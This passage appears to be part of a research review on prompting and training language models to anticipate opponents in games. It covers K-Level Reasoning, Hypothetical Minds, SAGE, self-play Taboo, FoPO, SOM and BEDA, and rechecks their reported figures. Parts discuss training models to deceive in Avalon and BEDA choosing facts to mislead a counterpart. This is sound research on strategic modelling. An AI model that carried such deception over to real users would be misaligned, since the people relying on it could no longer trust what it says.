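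To test the argument directly, researchers could train a model in theory of mind, have it play both deceiver and detector against untrained opponents, and compare how much its deception and detection improve. *AVCORP* (2026) provides suitable material for the detection side because it contains Avalon games with worked reasoning about what each player says and why. Trained models should also play each other, because an advantage over untrained opponents could disappear once both sides have improved.

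## Prompting and training models to anticipate opponents

Researchers have two main ways to make a language model better at anticipating opponents. They can build a procedure around the existing model, such as asking it what the opponent will do before asking for a move, or they can train the model on games. Either method can raise the model's score, but the model may be playing better against everyone without understanding its opponent any better.

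### Simulating the opponent's choice

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, turned the layers of "I think that you think" into a program that calls a language model repeatedly. To choose a move at level k, the program takes two steps:

1. It asks the model what each opponent would do at level k − 1, given the game and that opponent's past moves.
2. It gives the model those predicted moves and asks for the best reply.

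The model makes each prediction using the same procedure one level down. At level 1, it just chooses a move based on the game and its history. With five players, a level-2 decision takes 5 calls to the model (four predictions and one reply), and a level-3 decision takes 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 in a ten-round game of guessing 0.8 of the average. One player used one prompting method, and its four opponents all used another. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, a player using K-Level Reasoning at level 2 won 65% of rounds. A player that predicted its opponents' choices and picked its number in a single answer won 40%, no better than the 42% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so asking for a prediction was not enough. (The paper gives 32% for step-by-step reasoning, but its seven results average 42%.) Extra calls to the model don't explain K-Level Reasoning's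 higher win rate either, because a player that repeatedly criticised and revised its answer won only 37%.

Working out each opponent's choice separately seems to have helped. But the opponents were also GPT-4, so the model was simulating itself. The method might predict people or other models less well.

The method also requires setting the reasoning depth in advance. At level 3, GPT-4's guesses matched a reasoning depth of 1.89, compared with 0.25 without the method and 1.91 for financial newspaper readers. Greater depth helps only against opponents who reason just one step less deeply.

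### Hypotheses that have to predict well

Hypothetical Minds, which Logan Cross and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't assume a depth. The model proposes descriptions of the opponent's strategy in ordinary language and keeps the ones that predict well. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, set out a version with these steps:

1. The model reads the past rounds and proposes a strategy, such as "the opponent counters my previous move".
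2. It predicts the next move under each of the three best hypotheses so far.
3. After the opponent moves, each hypothesis gets a reward r of 1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one, and its value V changes: V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V).
4. Hypotheses with a value of at least 0.7 guide the next choice. If there are none, the model uses its latest hypothesis.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, because its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One mistake brings even a perfect value of 1 down to 0.4. This method suits opponents who follow a fixed rule but not those who partly choose at random. Against the hider who uses box 1 in 70% of rounds, the best possible hypothesis is right 70% of the time, so its value averages only 0.4 and the model would rarely rely on it for long.

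Good predictions can also lead to bad play. Liu and colleagues describe how Hypothetical Minds fails in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player nothing. The model expects cooperation and defects to earn 10, and then both players keep defecting. Over ten rounds it earns 28 points, compared with 60 for steady cooperation, even if it predicts every move correctly.

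Their own method adds a review of each round, in which the model compares its payoff with the best it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. This measure of regret can't solve the problem by itself, because if the opponent's move is fixed, defecting always has zero regret, while cooperating has a regret of 4 or 2. The model also has to consider how its choice will change the opponent's next move.

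### Starting from equilibrium play

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a strategy that is hard to exploit and let the model depart from it as evidence about the opponent grows. Before each decision, the model receives up to three kinds of information:

1. Equilibrium advice, such as "check 92.4%, bet 7.6%". An algorithm works this out beforehand by playing the game against itself many times and shifting towards the actions that would have done better.
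2. A probability for each of six playing styles. These probabilities give 85% of the weight to the opponent's whole history and 15% to the last ten games.
3. "What if" questions from similar situations earlier in the match, about possibilities the model may have overlooked.

The model then decides in words whether to follow the advice. If the whole history gives a 20% chance that the opponent is a calling station (a player who calls too many bets) and the last ten games give 80%, the model is given a combined estimate of 29%. The estimate therefore changes slowly when an opponent changes style.

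### What an exploiter risks

A player who departs from equilibrium play to exploit an opponent creates a pattern that the opponent can exploit in return. In the two-box hide-and-seek game below, the seeker opens box 1 more than half the time because the hider chose it in 70% of past rounds.

| How often the seeker opens box 1 | Average payoff if the hider still uses box 1 70% of the time | Average payoff if the hider has switched to always using box 2 |
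|---|---|---|
| 50% (equilibrium play) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −1.00 |

The seeker risks losing 0.25 points for every 0.1 points it could gain. If these are the only two possibilities, exploiting the hider raises the seeker's expected score only when the seeker is more than 71% sure that the old habit will continue. A smaller deviation reduces the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion.

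SAGE leaves this judgement to the language model, which sometimes deviates from the equilibrium advice on very little evidence. In one poker hand that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the model held the weakest card and the advice was to check 99.3% of the time. It bet instead, reasoning that its opponent was a "nit", a cautious player who folds too often, and won the hand. But it had given that style a probability of only 17.6%, barely above the 16.7% that each of the six styles would get with no evidence about the opponent.

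### SAGE in three games

Chen and colleagues tested SAGE with DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the model's reasoning mode off. They used three small games of hidden information:

- Leduc Hold'em is poker with six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting.
- In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two three-sided dice in secret. Players take turns to make higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges.
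- In Goofspiel, both players hold cards from 1 to 5 and secretly bid one of them for each prize card.

Each method played 60 games against each of six opponents with a set style, such as a bluffer or a cautious player. The table gives the average payoff per game.

| Method | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no help | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Model with equilibrium advice only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
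| Model with opponent beliefs only | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| Equilibrium strategy, no language model | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.817 | 0.472 | 2.836 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

SAGE earned 46% more than the unaided model in Leduc Hold'em, 128% more in Liar's Dice and 90% more in Goofspiel. Its lead over Hypothetical Minds in Liar's Dice could easily be due to chance, but SAGE used only about 10,800 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per game, compared with about 544,000 for Hypothetical Minds.

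SAGE's beliefs about its opponent helped most where they were accurate. In Goofspiel, it identified all six styles within about ten games, and removing the beliefs lowered its payoff by 0.97. Removing them lowered its payoff by only 0.13 in Leduc Hold'em, where it confused the two most aggressive styles. In Liar's Dice, it misjudged two of the six styles, and the drop was only 0.06. This is good evidence that, at least in Goofspiel, SAGE earned more because its beliefs about the opponent were accurate.

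Much of the improvement in Leduc Hold'em came from the equilibrium advice. When Chen and colleagues substituted a poorly trained equilibrium strategy, SAGE's payoff fell from 1.139 to 0.825, only slightly above the unaided model's 0.778.

SAGE then played 60 games against each of ten other methods. It broke even or came out ahead against five of them in Leduc Hold'em and against eight in each of the other games, although three of the eight results in Liar's Dice were exact ties. Its worst result was in Leduc Hold'em, where it lost 2.967 chips a game to the same language model given only equilibrium advice.

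Luck probably doesn't explain a loss of that size. SAGE also finished 0.5 chips a game ahead of the computed equilibrium strategy, and that lead was almost entirely luck, because nobody can expect to win more than a few hundredths of a chip a game against that strategy. The loss was about six times as large. SAGE had classified the opponent that beat it as a "maniac", someone who bets and raises wildly. If the label was wrong, SAGE was trying to exploit a weakness the opponent didn't have, and would have kept calling bets when the opponent often had the better hand.

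### Learning Taboo by self-play

Training can build good habits into the model itself, so that it needs no procedure during play. In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself. Cheng and colleagues applied this to Adversarial Taboo with two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B:

1. The models first imitated GPT-4's winning games, because they couldn't reliably follow the rules on their own.
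2. Each model played both attacker and defender, with target words from a list of 50,000 common words.
3. Training made messages from won games more likely and messages from lost games less likely. The updated model then played new games, for three rounds of training in all.

Taboo suits this kind of training because a program can determine the winner by checking for the target word. It is also a zero-sum game, so as either the attacker or the defender improves, the other's task gets harder. Cheng and colleagues report that the models improved on a broad range of reasoning tests and kept improving with each round.

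Those tests have no opponent, so they don't show whether the models became better at anticipating one. A model that plays only against a copy of itself can win by learning that copy's habits, which may not help against anyone else.

### Anticipating how a counterpart will learn

Wang and colleagues also used self-play, but they changed the training rule so that each player takes account of how the other is learning. They call the method Foresight Policy Optimization, or FoPO. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard way to train a model from rewards. For each message, PPO compares the updated model with the one that played the game:

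r = probability under the updated model / probability under the old model

PPO then maximises

O = min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage, or how much better the message turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r within a narrow range to prevent drastic changes. With ε = 0.2, for example, if a good message had a probability of 10% and now has 15%, r is 1.5 but PPO counts it as 1.2. Raising the probability further would earn nothing more. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the old one.

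Ordinary PPO treats the other player as fixed. FoPO borrows an idea from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a 2018 paper by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, in which a player considers the step that its opponent is about to take in its own training. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Instead of O₁(θ₁, θ₂), player 1 maximises

O₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ), where Δ = η∇₂O₂

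Here Δ is player 2's next learning step, ∇₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises a quantity fastest, and η sets how much weight foresight gets. For a small step, this is approximately

O₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δ · ∇₂O₁

so player 1 does well if player 2's learning happens to help player 1. Changing θ₁ affects the second part in two ways. It alters the step that player 2 takes, and it alters how much that step matters to player 1. Wang and colleagues keep only the first effect, which gives the foresight term:

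η × (∇₂O₁) · (∇₁∇₂O₂)

The factor ∇₁∇₂O₂ describes how a change in player 1 alters player 2's learning. It is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Wang and colleagues avoid computing the full table by treating player 2's objective as a product of the two players' probability ratios, r₁ × r₂ × A₂. The table then reduces to a product of ordinary gradients, which PPO can already calculate. Training still takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as with PPO.

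By the chain rule, the simplified term changes the probability of player 1's message in proportion to O₁ × A₂, player 1's result times player 2's. In Taboo, one player's win is the other's loss, so this product is negative if the advantages follow the final rewards. The term therefore makes training increase the probability of a winning message less and decrease the probability of a losing one more. That could stop an attacker from relying on a trick that defenders will soon learn to spot, but it is a much simpler adjustment than the word "foresight" suggests.

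Anticipating how a counterpart will learn is different from predicting its next move. An attacker with the word "banana" predicts a move when it expects a question about fruit salad to make this defender list some fruits. Anticipating learning means recognising that if attackers keep asking about fruit salad, defenders will learn over thousands of games to avoid naming fruit. FoPO addresses only the anticipation of learning, and only during training. After training, the model writes its messages without an extra step to forecast the reply. Both players in training are the same model with different instructions, so the model is anticipating its own learning.

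### The gains and a mistaken average

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They report that FoPO substantially outperformed PPO and the other methods in Taboo, as both attacker and defender, but they show the win rates only in a chart. Performance improved further when they combined the foresight term with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each attempt against several others at the same task.

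In a sample game, the FoPO-trained Llama had to lure a copy of itself into saying "appetency". After two questions about choosing food, the attacker asked for "the term for the desire or craving for food". The defender named the word and won. This is only one game, but an attacker that had learned to anticipate a defender should have avoided defining the word.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on seven unfamiliar games from γ-Bench, a collection of classic game-theory problems for groups of players. The table shows the averages for models trained on both Taboo and the cooperative description game, Cooperative RSA. ArCHer is a method for training models to plan across several messages.

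| Version | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, as printed | 51.90 | 51.49 |
| Untrained, recalculated from the seven scores | 51.53 | 57.75 |
| Trained to imitate example games | 57.23 | 60.96 |
| Then trained with PPO | 56.71 | 62.10 |
| Then trained with ArCHer | 54.46 | 60.53 |
| Then trained with FoPO | 60.08 | 64.30 |

The printed average for the untrained Qwen model is wrong. Its seven scores (95.28, 36.33, 80.92, 13.10, 10.61, 82.68 and 85.30) average 57.75. Training therefore adds 6.55 points in total, about half the 12.81 calculated from the printed figures. Almost half of the 6.55 points comes from imitating example games, before FoPO begins.

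The correction also changes the results for the other training games. Imitating games of 20 Questions or Guess My City lowered Qwen's average by about 2.5 points, although it had seemed to raise it by more than 3. Taboo and Cooperative RSA now look more useful by comparison, since training on either one still raised the average slightly.

FoPO beat PPO in every comparison, but the size of its lead doesn't fit the explanation very well. If the foresight term works by anticipating a strategic counterpart, it should help most in games that have one, and less in 20 Questions and Guess My City, where the other player only answers questions truthfully.

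| Training games | FoPO's lead over PPO, Llama-3-8B | FoPO's lead over PPO, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.46 | 1.75 |
| Cooperative RSA | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| Taboo and Cooperative RSA | 3.37 | 2.20 |
| 20 Questions | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Guess My City | 1.10 | 2.44 |

Llama shows the expected pattern, but Qwen gained at least as much from the games without a strategic counterpart. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that FoPO generalises, but it could equally mean that the extra term improves training for reasons unrelated to foresight. Some of these differences may also be noise, because each score averages five runs and the tables don't show how much the runs varied.

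### Does γ-Bench measure prediction?

A good γ-Bench score doesn't require good predictions, because some of the games have a best move that is the same whatever the others do. In the diner's dilemma, for example, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each person chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. In the standard version, a selfish diner does better in any single round by choosing the expensive dish, whatever the others order, because they pay most of the extra cost.

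The diner's dilemma has a large effect on the averages. The Llama model trained with FoPO on both games scored 98.40 in it, while DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model, scored 5.72. Over all seven games, the Llama model averages 60.08 and DeepSeek 57.39. Without the diner's dilemma, DeepSeek leads by 66.0 to 53.7. A model's overall rank can therefore depend on whether it has learned one habit.

Prediction matters more in the bar game, where going out is enjoyable only if not too many others go. More than half of FoPO's lead over PPO for Qwen came from this game, where FoPO scored 52.33 and PPO scored 43.83 after training on both Taboo and Cooperative RSA. But after training on Taboo alone, FoPO scored 35.33, less than PPO's 38.50 and slightly less than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to forecast attendance, so FoPO's higher score may reflect a better habit, such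 as staying at home more often, rather than better prediction.

### Separating better opponent modelling from better play

The most direct solution is to score forecasts separately from results. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that builds a diagram of how the opponent decides. After each move, GPT-4o suggests what the opponent may have believed or wanted, and the method keeps the most frequent explanations. To predict the next move, the model follows the diagram from what the opponent can see to its likely beliefs and then to its action. Cao and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time in a game where players try to guess 0.8 of the average guess.

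| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct links from observations to actions | 30.4% | 19% |
| With the opponent's possible beliefs added | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely supported explanations removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of past successful predictions (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

Forecasts and results improved together, which is better evidence of opponent modelling than a win rate alone. But the gains were not proportional. The direct links cut the deviation by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 15 points, while adding beliefs cut the deviation by only 3.3 points and raised the win rate by 32. Small improvements may matter more once a forecast is nearly right, or the added beliefs may also have helped the model choose its reply.

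Another useful check is to give the model false or shuffled information about its opponent. If it plays just as well, it wasn't using the information. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included such a check. BEDA uses a small separate model to estimate which facts the other player knows. To mislead, it picks a true fact that the other player probably doesn't know, and a language model builds its next message around that fact. To cooperate, it picks something both players know.

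Li and colleagues compared these estimates with random ones and with no estimates in two games. In one, a homeowner tries to steer a burglar towards the wrong container. In the other, two players try to find the one friend they have in common.

| Information about the other player | Misleading the burglar, average of seven models | Finding the mutual friend, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 68.8% |
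| Random estimates | 58.8% | 33.3% |
| BEDA's estimates | 68.3% | 70.4% |

In the burglar game, random estimates raised the average success rate by only 2 points, while BEDA's raised it by 11. Most of the benefit therefore came from accurate information rather than just from having a fact to build each message around. Both comparisons are necessary, as the game of mutual friends shows. There, BEDA gained less than 2 points over using no estimates, and it beat random estimates by 37 points only because the random ones hurt performance so much.

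A method should also work against opponents its designers didn't plan for. The opponents in SAGE's main test used the same six styles that SAGE had to choose from, so the test didn't measure whether it could recognise an unfamiliar one. Its more mixed results against other methods are a better guide to how it performs against unfamiliar opponents. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, report that their method also works against unseen strategies in MicroRTS, a simple war game. A language model identifies the opponent's strategy, and a small network, trained on the results of earlier battles, searches for the best counter-strategy. The unseen strategies still had to fit a description with six features, such as when to build barracks and whether to attack, so an opponent whose main idea lay outside those features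 would be a harder test.

Researchers could run the same checks on FoPO. Before and after training, they could show the model recorded Taboo games between unfamiliar players and ask it to predict the defender's next reply. They could also repeat the training with player 2's result taken from a different game. If the model improved as much as it did with the result from the same game, the foresight term would be helping for some reason other than teaching the model to anticipate its counterpart.
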